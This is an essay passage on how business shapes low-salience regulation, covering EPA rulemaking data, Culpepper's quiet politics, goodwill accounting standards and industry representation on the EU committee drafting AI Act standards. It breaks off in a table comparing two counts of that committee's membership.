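The United States offers better evidence on this lower level, because its agencies write much of the detail themselves and keep files on it. They make most of their binding rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The account of it in Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, has roughly six steps:

1. The agency develops a proposal. It reads the technical literature, hires contractors, asks firms for data and meets interested parties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent nearly four years on this step, on average, for its rules on toxic air pollution.
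2. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. Anyone may send written comments. On the air pollution rules, EPA typically allowed 60 to 90 days.
4. The agency must consider every comment. It answers the significant ones and revises the rule where it thinks they are right.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation. EPA took about a year and a half to get here from the proposal.
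6. Anyone still dissatisfied may ask the agency to reconsider, or sue. Courts generally hear only those who commented, and only on points that somebody raised in enough detail.

Legally, a pensioner has the same right to comment on a proposed rule as an oil company. But that right begins only when the agency publishes its proposal, and much of the work is done by then. Before that, the agency may hold any number of meetings and calls with outsiders, and the law generally doesn't require it to record them.

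The courts have unintentionally made this early period more important. To ensure that the public has a fair chance to comment, a court may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. To avoid having to repeat the process, agencies try to have a rule almost finished before asking for public comment. Donald Elliott, once EPA's chief lawyer, compared the comment period to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere.

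Well-organised firms know to get involved early in rulemaking. Legal scholar Cary Coglianese interviewed a corporate official who had spent about nine months on a 300-page document that included a draft regulation, and had given it to EPA before the agency really started its own work. A citizen who waits for the comment period gets involved years later than that official did.

Participation can drop again when a rule is challenged in court. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups commented on a rule about wood preservatives, and three groups went on to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active earlier but took no part in the lawsuit. Settlement talks in a lawsuit can reopen the rule in private.

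### Ninety rules on toxic air

Wagner and colleagues followed 90 EPA rules through all these steps. The rules limited toxic emissions from large industrial sites, with a separate rule for each industry, such as boat building, coke ovens and cellulose products. These were nearly all the rules of this kind that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students went through the agency's files and recorded each contact with an outside party by date, type and sender.

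| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments per rule on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

*(Averages from Wagner and colleagues. Most of the remaining comments came from state and other governments.)*

The imbalance between industry and public-interest groups is even larger before a rule is proposed than in the comments. Across all 90 rules, industry had roughly 7,500 informal meetings, calls and letters with EPA, and public-interest groups had about 60. Industry averaged another 86 exchanges per rule that began with a formal request from EPA for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule before the proposal.

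These counts are incomplete because EPA didn't have to log early contacts, although former employees told the researchers that staff logged contacts regardless of who had made them. A two-minute phone call also counts the same as a long technical letter. More importantly, the agency itself started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry, so some of the imbalance comes from officials looking for information.

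Newspapers covered toxic air pollution but mostly ignored the rules that limit it. Over nineteen years, major papers ran 32 articles on individual rules in the set, covering only 12 of the 90. The same papers ran 485 general articles about toxic air pollution from large industrial sources.

Public-interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on rules that newspapers covered, against 1.4 on other rules. About 60 per cent of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so at least some of the time the groups' activity probably made the rule newsworthy, rather than publicity drawing in the groups.

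Firms and states commented more on rules that cost society over $100 million a year than on less expensive ones. Public-interest groups did not, although the more expensive rules might be expected to matter more to the people breathing the air.

Environmental groups had not simply lost interest, however. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders enforcing deadlines set by Congress, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public-interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those orders. Deadline suits cost little because the only facts in dispute are whether the law sets a date and whether the agency has missed it. The plaintiff nearly always wins, and the victory may get into the papers. Arguing about the emissions of a coke oven is expensive and gets little publicity even if it succeeds. So the groups forced EPA to write the rules and then mostly left the contents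 to others. The deadlines may have backfired a little, since an agency in a hurry depends even more on whoever already has the data.

The air toxics figures are towards the extreme end. Jason and Susan Yackee studied forty less prominent rules from four federal agencies and found that business sent 57 per cent of the comments and public-interest groups 6 per cent. Coglianese looked at 25 significant EPA rules and found that businesses took part in 96 per cent of them and national environmental groups in 44 per cent. The share for business varies, but public-interest groups are scarce in all these samples.

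Steven Croley is more optimistic, arguing that few agency decisions with significant stakes now escape public attention or participation completely. His case studies cover highly visible rules, where advocacy for the public was impressive, so his evidence is compatible with the air toxics figures. Gormley would expect both findings, but according to Wagner and colleagues, he would not have expected rules central to public health to end up in the board room. It seems that a rule can end up there even when its subject is frightening.

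### The cost of keeping up

Olson's theory explains why large, scattered groups organise less than small ones with a lot at stake. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) adds that technical rulemaking worsens the large groups' disadvantage, because each participant can make it harder for everyone else to take part.

Appeal courts restrict the length of written arguments, and sometimes even specify the margins and font size, so lawyers have to decide what matters. Agencies accept submissions of any length and must consider all of them, while the senders bear none of the burden of reading them. Wagner calls this lack of a limit "filter failure".

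The law also encourages both commenters and agencies to write too much. A party can usually sue only over points that somebody raised in the comments, so a careful lawyer raises everything in detail. Congress asked agencies for a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose, but courts have overturned rules because that statement contained too little and never because it contained too much. Officials therefore defend every point, which makes the rule harder to read as well.

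Suppose tracking one rule properly takes 400 hours of expert time at $100 an hour. A boat builders' association with one rule to track pays $40,000. An environmental group concerned with toxic air has 90 rules to track, which would cost $3.6 million. If it has $400,000, it can track ten. If the volume of material doubles, the boat builders pay $80,000, which may be worth it for a rule that governs their whole trade. The environmental group can then track only five rules, even though nobody has excluded it.

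As costs rise, groups with little money drop out, sometimes halfway through, when they can no longer justify the work to donors. Wagner's shorter version of 2011 describes how the agency then faces a stream of material from one side, with no opponent to point out which parts are wrong or trivial. This is called "information capture". Unlike the familiar kind of regulatory capture, with its gifts and promises of jobs, it can happen to honest officials who are trying to resist it, even when the firms don't intend it and are only being thorough.

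Some participants plan how they take part. In a 1978 book on the strategic use of regulatory procedure, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam advised firms that had to hand over a damaging fact to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

The argument describes incentives persuasively, but the evidence for it is less direct. Public-interest groups were absent from many of the air toxics rules, which fits the argument, but donors may not have cared about coke ovens, or the groups may have thought the law left EPA little discretion. The EU results fit only in part, because more complex proposals drew neither more nor less varied participants. The argument also depends on distinguishing excessive information from necessary information, and an engineer and a campaigner will disagree about which is which. A better test would compare similar rules with long and short files, and check whether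 the groups with the smallest budgets drop out of the long ones first.

Wagner proposes several remedies, including limiting what participants may submit, appointing advocates for unrepresented interests, and having judges defer more readily to an agency when both sides have taken part. Limits would cost the least but carry the most risk, because material that a busy official would rather skip may contain a fact that would have changed the rule.

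### Who might protect the people who are absent

Rules on coke ovens arguably ought to involve people who know about coke ovens. The law told EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, so the agency had to learn which plants those were and how they achieved their results. One EPA official told Coglianese that staff who worked alone from textbooks would write ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

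Shapiro, Fisher and Wagner question whether balanced lobbying is the right goal. They think American administrative law went wrong in the 1970s, when it began to treat rulemaking as a substitute for politics in which every interest needed a representative. In their view, an agency's legitimacy depends more on the expert judgment of its officials than on whether every interest is represented. If so, a count of comments measures the wrong thing, and an agency could hear mostly from industry and still write a good rule.

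This is a sound defence of asking industry for facts, but a weaker one of asking almost nobody else. EPA also commissioned an average of more than twenty contractor studies per rule, and some states sent it the permits they had already imposed on factories. Independent knowledge was available, but somebody had to pay for it. It matters that industry and EPA talked for years before anybody else saw a draft, because an official's judgment is only as independent as the information behind it.

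Officials may still speak for people who don't take part. In an earlier article on electricity and other utilities, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) distinguished citizen groups from "proxy advocates", state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel who argue the public's case as part of their job. A salaried advocate doesn't need donors and can spend months on something dull. State regulators played a similar part in some air toxics rules. In a sample of 35 rules, the state regulators that took a clear position mostly wanted more protection, but states disagreed with one another on most of the rules.

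Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA staff can protect the public by proposing a stricter rule than they want and letting industry bargain it down. Judges examine each objection separately and give the agency no credit for being reasonable overall, and officials can't know in advance how many objections will arrive. The White House office that reviews major rules doesn't obviously offset industry's influence either. Croley found that 56 per cent of its meetings about rules were with industry alone, and 10 per cent with public-interest groups alone.

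Members of Congress took little interest once the drafting had begun. They contacted EPA 46 times about the 90 rules, and all those contacts concerned just 16 of them. However, Congress had already written a precise test into the law, which required existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 per cent in their industry. Precise laws like this protect people who will never read the rules, but Congress seems to write them mostly where voters are already worried. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, a conference paper, reports that US statutes leave agencies less discretion on subjects that the public has tended over the years to name as the country's most important problem. On other subjects, agencies have more discretion and fewer people watch how they use it.

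The courts were effective when somebody used them. When Wagner and colleagues wrote, six of the air toxics rules had reached a final judgment, and environmental groups had won five of those cases. In some, the judges sharply criticized EPA for failing to follow the law. But Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that the courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules. The cases that reach judgment probably involve some of the clearest violations, so the groups' success in them is weak evidence about the other rules.

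A group also can't easily avoid the expense of commenting on a proposed rule and then challenge the rule in court later. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to consider several groups' challenges to one of EPA's air toxics rules because the groups had not filed written comments. They pointed to comments from state governments instead, but the court found those too vague to count.

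## How much influence business gains when few are watching

Nearly all the input on the toxic air rules came from industry, but that alone doesn't show how much industry changed the rules. To measure influence, a researcher needs to know what each side wanted, what it got, and what it would have got if it had kept quiet. Nobody can observe that last outcome, so every study of influence relies on some substitute for it.

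### Why politicians defer to managers

The best-known account of business influence over little-noticed rules comes from Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. The argument has four steps:

1. Voters can follow only a few issues at a time, and politicians have a fair idea which ones.
2. On those issues, a party that ignores voters may lose the next election. On other issues, it gains almost nothing by learning the subject and picking a fight with the firms concerned. In the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper concludes that thwarting managers is irrational for politicians when neither voters nor the media care.
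3. Managers care a great deal, understand the subject better than legislators do, and can pay people to explain it. Legislators and reporters therefore defer to them.
4. Once many voters start to care, politicians and reporters find the subject worth learning. Managers then have to look for allies and persuade the public, and they often lose.

The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, reduces all this to one sentence: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

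Culpepper holds that business managers' influence comes from lobbying capacity and deference, "not campaign donations". Wealth still matters, because lobbyists cost money too. But if Culpepper is right, a strict cap on donations would change few technical rules.

Expertise also gets managers onto the committees that write the rules. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code for running companies. According to *Quiet politics*, a former chief executive chaired it, and the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange had representatives on it, but trade unions did not. The committee made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Finance scholars call this a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper thinks it served the managers well, because they kept their defences against takeovers, which was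 their first priority.

The Peters code was informal, meaning that no law stood behind it. Culpepper crosses this distinction with salience to get four kinds of politics.

| | Informal rules | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Social partner bargaining: employers and unions negotiate while the public watches | Partisan contestation: parties fight over a law |
| **Low salience** | Private interest governance: business writes and runs its own rules | Bureaucratic network negotiation: managers and specialist officials work out the law together |

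*(The names are Culpepper's, the descriptions illustrative.)*

Managers have the most freedom under private interest governance, because they can change the rules without asking anybody. Under bureaucratic network negotiation, they still have few opponents but must persuade officials. A European technical standard combines the two, since a private body drafts it and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

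### Takeovers in four countries

Culpepper's main evidence concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. New owners may dismiss staff, sell off divisions and abandon old understandings about wages and pensions, so ordinary people have a lot at stake, but they rarely take an interest in takeover rules. *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, the book's first chapter, explains that hostile takeovers have long been routine in Britain and the United States but were extremely rare in continental Europe and Japan until international investors began pressing for change in the 1990s.

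French companies became open to takeover even though French politicians like to denounce free markets and the prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called for "economic patriotism" in 2005. The chapter *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany* attributes this to managers, many of whom had decided in the 1990s to grow by buying other firms. Friendly companies had protected one another by holding each other's shares. Managers gave up these holdings, and didn't need Parliament to do so because the arrangement was informal. Managers who favoured open markets also took over the employers' organisations, which then lobbied for laws to support such markets.

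In Germany, by contrast, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder spoke favourably of hostile takeovers in 1999, but managers of large firms wanted to keep their protection against such bids, and hostile takeovers remained rare.

In the Netherlands, the Liberal Party was in government from 1994 to 2006 and wanted to weaken companies' defences, with the support of institutional investors such as pension funds. According to *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*, a well-organised managers' lobby defeated its reforms throughout that period.

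Japan is the least clear case. The protection that long-term shareholders had given managers collapsed between 1996 and 2005, and disputes over takeovers moved to the courts. Hostile bids became more common but rarely succeeded. In *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, Culpepper acknowledges that scholars still disagreed, when the book went to press, about how open the Japanese market had become.

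Culpepper concludes that the rules favoured by managers of large firms won in all four countries. The comparison helps rule out other explanations because managers in different countries wanted different things. If global finance alone had driven the changes, France and Germany should have moved in the same direction. If politicians' stated views had decided the outcome, France should have stayed closed and the Netherlands should have opened up.

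The argument risks being circular, because a researcher can easily infer what managers wanted from what they got. Culpepper tried to avoid this by interviewing participants and tracing each decision step by step. Political parties may also matter more than he allows. Callaghan (2009), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and the Politics of Corporate Governance*, studied British, French and German debates on takeovers since the 1950s, and argues that party positions depend partly on how widely people own shares. That suggests parties had their own reasons for the positions they took. But a party can still fail to get its position enacted, as the Dutch Liberals did.

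### Executive pay

All four takeover cases drew little public attention, so Culpepper turns to executive pay to show what happens when the public takes an interest. Managers bring the same expertise, lobbyists and contacts to both subjects, and they are more united on pay than on most issues, yet they often lose on pay. In 2013, for example, Swiss voters chose to restrict it although business opposed the restrictions. Takeovers probably affect more workers' lives than a chief executive's bonus does, so the importance of the subject doesn't explain the difference.

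But pay is also much easier to understand than takeover law, since anybody can compare a chief executive's salary with their own. So comparing the two can't separate the effect of public attention from that of simplicity. A better test would follow one complex rule before and after a surge of attention, such as the surge in attention to accountants' conflicts of interest when the energy company Enron collapsed.

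Culpepper has since disagreed with Morgan and Ibsen about whether political actors create salience. He accepts that it rises and falls with events, but thinks voters in most places tend to care about certain issues, including executive pay, immigration and income tax. If he is right, business can expect trouble on those issues almost anywhere, and campaigners will probably struggle to interest voters in test methods.

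### Thin political markets

Accounting rules are a good place to look for business influence because they are important, dull, and written by a private standards body. In *Thin Political Markets*, Ramanna (2015), a business-school professor, describes ten years of research on how such bodies work. He estimates that only five to fifty people in the world are truly expert on a typical accounting question, and that they usually also have the most money at stake in the answer. He calls this a thin political market, in which a few firms have both a large stake and the expertise, while everyone else has a small stake and doesn't know that a decision is being made.

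His main example is the American standard on goodwill. When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the value of the target's assets minus its debts. Accountants call the excess goodwill, and it roughly represents the future profits the buyer hopes for. If someone pays $100,000 for a coffee shop with $75,000 in assets and $30,000 in debts, $55,000 of the price is goodwill.

Under the old rule, a buyer that expected the benefits to last ten years subtracted a tenth of the goodwill ($5,500 for the coffee shop) from its profits each year. Investment banks, which earn fees from mergers, disliked the rule because it made buyers look less profitable. They suggested that managers instead estimate from time to time what the goodwill was still worth, and record a loss only if its value had fallen.

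Say the shop earns $8,000 a year before any charge for goodwill. After four years it is doing worse than the buyer hoped, and an impartial observer would value the goodwill at $20,000.

| Over four years | Charge for goodwill | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | $22,000 | $10,000 profit |
| New rule, candid manager | $35,000 | $3,000 loss |
| New rule, optimistic manager | $0 | $32,000 profit |

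*(The purchase is Ramanna's example. The later figures are invented, and the old rule's figure leaves out any extra write-down.)*

If a manager is candid, the new rule gives investors a clearer warning than the old one did. But outsiders can't verify the manager's estimate, and the manager's bonus may depend on it. Ramanna and Ross Watts studied firms that very likely should have recorded a goodwill loss and found that only 31 per cent did. Chief executives were less likely to record a loss when it would affect their bonuses.

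The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, discussed the question at two private meetings in 2000. Representatives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three large audit firms attended the May meeting. In September the board heard from Merrill Lynch, an association of Silicon Valley firms, and Cisco Systems, a technology company that frequently bought other companies. The standard the board issued in 2001 largely followed their proposals.

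Ramanna criticises Cisco for recording no substantial goodwill loss after its market value fell by nearly 70 per cent, or about $350 billion, in 2000 and 2001. This example is weaker than it looks because, on those figures, Cisco was still worth about $150 billion. That was well above the $101 billion of total assets on its books in 2013, so the company could plausibly argue that its goodwill had kept its value. The 31 per cent figure is better evidence, though it depends on the researchers' judgment of when a loss was due.

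The audit firm Ernst & Young raised no objection to these subjective estimates when the board was writing the standard. When shareholders later sued over a client's failure to record a loss, the firm's lawyers argued that such estimates were "inherently judgmental and predictive", so an auditor could hardly be held responsible for them, and the firm won. Audit firms had also influenced an auditing rule that further protected auditors who followed a set procedure.

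Ramanna sees two differences between this and Olson's problem of large groups that fail to organise. First, politicians and reporters often protect unorganised people on prominent issues such as health care, but rarely do so on accounting. Second, the relevant knowledge comes from doing the work, so a government can't simply hire a neutral expert. Ramanna probably overstates the second difference. He is an accounting professor, and he identified what was wrong with the goodwill rule. As one remedy, he also proposes that academics, retired executives and retired regulators with no ties to the board review its work every ten years.

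He would also require lobbyists to affirm, under penalty of liability, that their proposals serve the public, and would publicly honour managers who put the system before their own firm. A banker who sincerely believes that mergers benefit everyone could make that affirmation and still ask for the same rule. The review is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience.

The board had also proposed to abolish "pooling", a method that let merging companies combine their books without recording any goodwill. In an earlier paper, *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, Ramanna (2007) found evidence that the board adopted the new goodwill rule in response to political pressure over that proposal. Firms that wanted to keep pooling were linked to members of Congress through political contributions. They lost pooling but got a generous goodwill rule, which looks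 more like a compromise than a clear victory. The finding also complicates Culpepper's claim about donations. Quiet expertise may have shaped the rule's details, but campaign money may have helped make the board more willing to listen.

### Do agencies do what business asks?

Individual cases can be unusual, so some researchers have looked for influence across many rules. They usually compare an agency's proposal with its final rule to see whether the changes go in the direction commenters wanted.

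Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) found that business sent most of the comments on a set of less prominent American rules. They also tested whether comments influenced the final rules, analysing more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments had an important influence, and that influence was greater when business sent a larger share of the comments.

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) comes closer to Culpepper's theory because it also measures attention. It uses forty rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. The groups had less influence on a rule when Congress was paying attention to it, but attention from the president made no such difference. Congressional attention is a reasonable stand-in for public attention, because members of Congress have to win elections.

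Similar results appear at the White House office that reviews major rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed there. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had.

These studies could easily understate the influence of business because they start with the published proposal, and by then industry may have spent years talking to the agency. A firm that got everything it wanted in the draft appears to have had no influence, since nothing changes afterwards. If a firm persuades the agency not to propose a rule at all, the case never enters the data.

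They could also overstate it. Firms usually ask for lighter requirements, and agencies have their own reasons to trim a proposal, such as fear of losing in court. A firm may also have pointed out a mistake. If an engineer tells an agency that its test would destroy the machine it is meant to measure, and the agency changes the test, the change will appear in the statistics as business influence.

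### Money and the status quo

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, found money much less useful than most people would expect. The researchers wanted a sample of ordinary issues, because famous ones give a misleading picture. They drew organisations from official lobbying records, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to what the government pays for social workers' visits to nursing homes.

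The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They identified 2,221 advocates on these issues and 214 "sides", meaning sets of people who wanted the same result. They then followed each issue for about four years to see who got what they wanted. Little happened on most of them. A side's resources were only weakly related to its success, and one of the best predictors of success was whether the side was defending the existing policy.

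Part of the reason is that the sides were mixed, since about 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials and rich and poor groups often ended up as allies. Wealth can also shape policy before the current fight begins, which makes its effect hard to see. Suppose existing policy survives on 70 of 100 issues, regardless of which side has more money. If the richer side defends existing policy on 50 issues, it wins 35 of those and 15 of the other 50, for a total of 50. If it defends existing policy on 80, it wins 56 of those and 6 of the other 20, for a total of 62. The 12 extra wins come from having got the policies it wanted years earlier.

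Baumgartner and colleagues note that the sample may also undercount matters handled only by agencies, because the engineers and lawyers who work on them often don't register as lobbyists. Quiet politics should be strongest in these matters. The status quo also offers firms less protection once a legislature has ordered an agency to write a rule. A firm can no longer win by preventing change, so it has to influence what the rule contains, and its expertise becomes more valuable.

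Histories of American policy give another reason not to assume that business always wins. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), when historians credit interest groups with a significant policy change, the groups often claim to represent the public, even though business lobbies are far more numerous. Nor have historians reported more group influence overall as lobbying has grown since the 1960s. This fits Culpepper's argument fairly well, since historians tend to write about big, visible changes and rarely about technical ones such as goodwill accounting rules.

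### Which businesses win, and why it was quiet

Businesses rarely share a single interest. Pension funds and other investors lost the Dutch takeover dispute, although they had ample money and expertise. After the financial crisis, the British banks facing tough new rules stopped defending their common interests once reform looked certain, and each lobbied over its own problems. A government can take advantage of such divisions.

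Quiet politics favours well-organised insiders, who are not always businesses. In Denmark they include the leading trade unions, which have long made private deals with employers. Disagreement among insiders can also protect the public by accident, because a rival firm has the knowledge and motive to expose a bad argument. The public is most at risk when all the experts gain from the same rule, as the banks, auditors and companies that often buy others apparently did with the accounting rule for goodwill.

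Culpepper argues that business wins because an issue draws little public attention, but business victories may also cause attention to fade. After twelve years of defeat, Dutch reformers had little reason to keep calling journalists. Campaigners also tend to publicise disputes they think they can win, which makes publicity look more powerful than it is. The best evidence would come from sudden surges of attention that neither side planned, with everything else about the rule unchanged.

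### Telling capture from agreement

If a committee sets the width of the cylinder used to test toys at exactly the figure toy makers proposed, the toy makers may have captured the committee, or their figure may have been right. To show regulatory capture, a critic has to establish what the public interest required, that the rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry's actions caused the departure.

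The takeover cases are good evidence of managers' power, but they don't establish that managers harmed the public, because people reasonably disagree about whether hostile takeovers benefit a country. French managers opened their market to takeovers and German managers kept theirs closed, and it would be odd to say that both harmed the public merely because both got their way. The comment studies have the same limitation, because they measure which way a rule moved but not whether the change was an improvement.

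The goodwill standard comes much closer. By a widely accepted benchmark, profit should reflect the costs of earning it, and firms often failed to record losses that were probably due. In *The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting*, the published version of the thesis research, Ramanna (2008) also found that firms lobbied harder for the standard when it would give them more discretion. If they had supported it simply because it was better accounting, the discretion it gave each firm should not have mattered. Board members may still have sincerely preferred the new method, but capture doesn't require them to have been dishonest.

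Similar checks would work for other technical rules. A researcher could check whether a firm tells regulators one thing and its investors or a court another, as Ernst & Young more or less did. She could ask independent specialists to judge the rule without telling them who proposed it. She could compare how officials treat equally well-supported comments from a company and a consumer group. If they accept both, industry's high success rate may only mean that it sends more good comments.

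### Populism and divided news

Culpepper reassessed his theory in 2021, after a decade in which populist parties had drawn much more public attention to politics. Quiet politics depends on respect for expertise, access to elite networks and a united business community, and he thinks populism weakens all three. Voters who distrust experts are less likely to accept that a committee of experts should decide. Populists also campaign on issues that divide the business community. In the Brexit referendum, large financial and manufacturing companies supported staying in the European Union, while smaller firms were much more divided.

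Governments still made private deals with companies. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government attacked foreign banks and imposed punishing taxes on them, but kept accommodating German car makers because the economy needed their investment. Irish governments protected favourable tax policies for American technology companies through a severe financial crisis. Culpepper calls this structural power, the influence a firm has because a country depends on its investment. He concedes that political scientists, including himself, had focused too much on business associations and too little on individual companies such as Google and Amazon.

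Business has also learned to win some fights that the public follows closely. When Swiss campaigners proposed a higher inheritance tax, business associations united against it and warned that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated the warning and voters rejected the tax. British companies gave similar warnings before the Brexit referendum, but they were divided, and their opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear". Public attention therefore seems to reduce the advantage of business without reliably reversing it.

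Culpepper worries most about how divided news audiences have become. In his theory, the public's main defence against business is that reporters can draw everyone's attention to the same issue. But supporters of different parties increasingly follow different outlets, which often cover entirely different stories, so half the country can hear constantly about a scandal that the other half barely knows about. He therefore thinks such gaps in coverage threaten democracy more than a loud argument that everyone hears, "even a populist one".

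## Who writes the European Union's AI standards

The American goodwill rule came from a private board that few people outside finance followed. The European Union has given a similar job for AI to JTC 21, a private committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The committee is writing the standards that companies will use to comply with the AI Act of 2024, the EU's main AI law. It works much like the committee that chose the width of the toy cylinder, but its subject is harder. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights as well as product safety.

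### What the AI Act leaves open

Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, courts and critical infrastructure. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the risks to people's safety and rights, use suitable data, keep records, tell customers how the software works, allow human oversight, and make the software accurate and robust. Once it has taken precautions, the remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act gives no figures for this. It doesn't specify how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men, or how closely the training data must resemble the people who will apply.

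The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to fill these gaps in May 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final text. The original request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. (A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.)

The standards matter because following a cited one brings the presumption of conformity, as the European Commission notes in the 2025 request. The same is true for toys. If the hiring firm follows a cited standard on bias, an authority that still thinks the software breaks the Act's rules on bias has to show why. The firm may ignore the standard, but must then work out and defend its own reading of the law. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the firm will ever check for a problem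 the standard leaves out.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every prescribed step for finding and treating bias, "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

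### How an expert joins the committee

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and most experts reach JTC 21 through one of these. The route has five steps:

1. The expert or her employer joins a national body, which usually charges a membership fee.
2. The national body runs a "mirror committee" on AI, which agrees the country's position and sends people to JTC 21.
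3. Experts draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
4. The national bodies vote on the draft. To pass, it needs the support of enough members, and of members representing enough of the population.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard and decides whether to cite it.

Some participants in the meetings can't vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission staff were registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them. Four EU-accredited groups, representing consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small businesses, also attend without a vote.

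This route favors large multinationals. A small German software firm can join DIN, while a company with offices in ten countries can join ten national bodies and argue for the same position in all of them. An anonymous expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and, the expert said, "they all have the same line manager". One anecdote can't show how often this happens. But Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from different countries defending comments made by their own company.

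The few national bodies that publish their membership lists have mostly business members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society (Britain still takes part in European standard-setting after Brexit). Outsiders also get little help joining. The European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the fourteen member states surveyed had no office or contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part in national standard-setting.

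Membership lists also overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Microsoft also hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, so leading these delegations doesn't give Microsoft their votes. But a respected person who has time to attend every meeting can do a lot to shape that position before the committee agrees on it.

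### Two rulings on private standards

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin, using crushed rock under the floors. After the building was finished, its floors and ceilings cracked, and the company sued the rock's supplier. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. In 2016 the Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Although a private body writes the standard, it does so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and following the standard has legal effects.

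The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. The Commission refused to provide the documents, which national standards bodies normally sell. In 2024 the Court ruled that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that applies to them, including harmonised standards.

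If, as the two rulings indicate, standards are part of EU law, it is harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for how they are drafted. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025 to the Commission's president, notes that the 2016 ruling requires "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The Commission had recently told campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

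Neither ruling gave the public access to the drafting. Anyone should be able to read a finished AI standard once the Commission cites it, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else took part. Wagner and her colleagues could count industry's contacts with the American environmental agency because the agency kept files that outsiders could search. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do the same for AI standards, which is largely why people still disagree about who the committee's members are.

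### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission have each given figures on the membership of JTC 21, and these appear to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| **Method** | Searched for people linked to JTC 21, mostly on LinkedIn | Asked members and observers to describe themselves |
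| **People counted** | 143 | 146, out of 195 eligible |
| **Main result** | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and universities, or independent |
| **Consultants** | Counted alongside companies | Category not stated in the Commission's summary |

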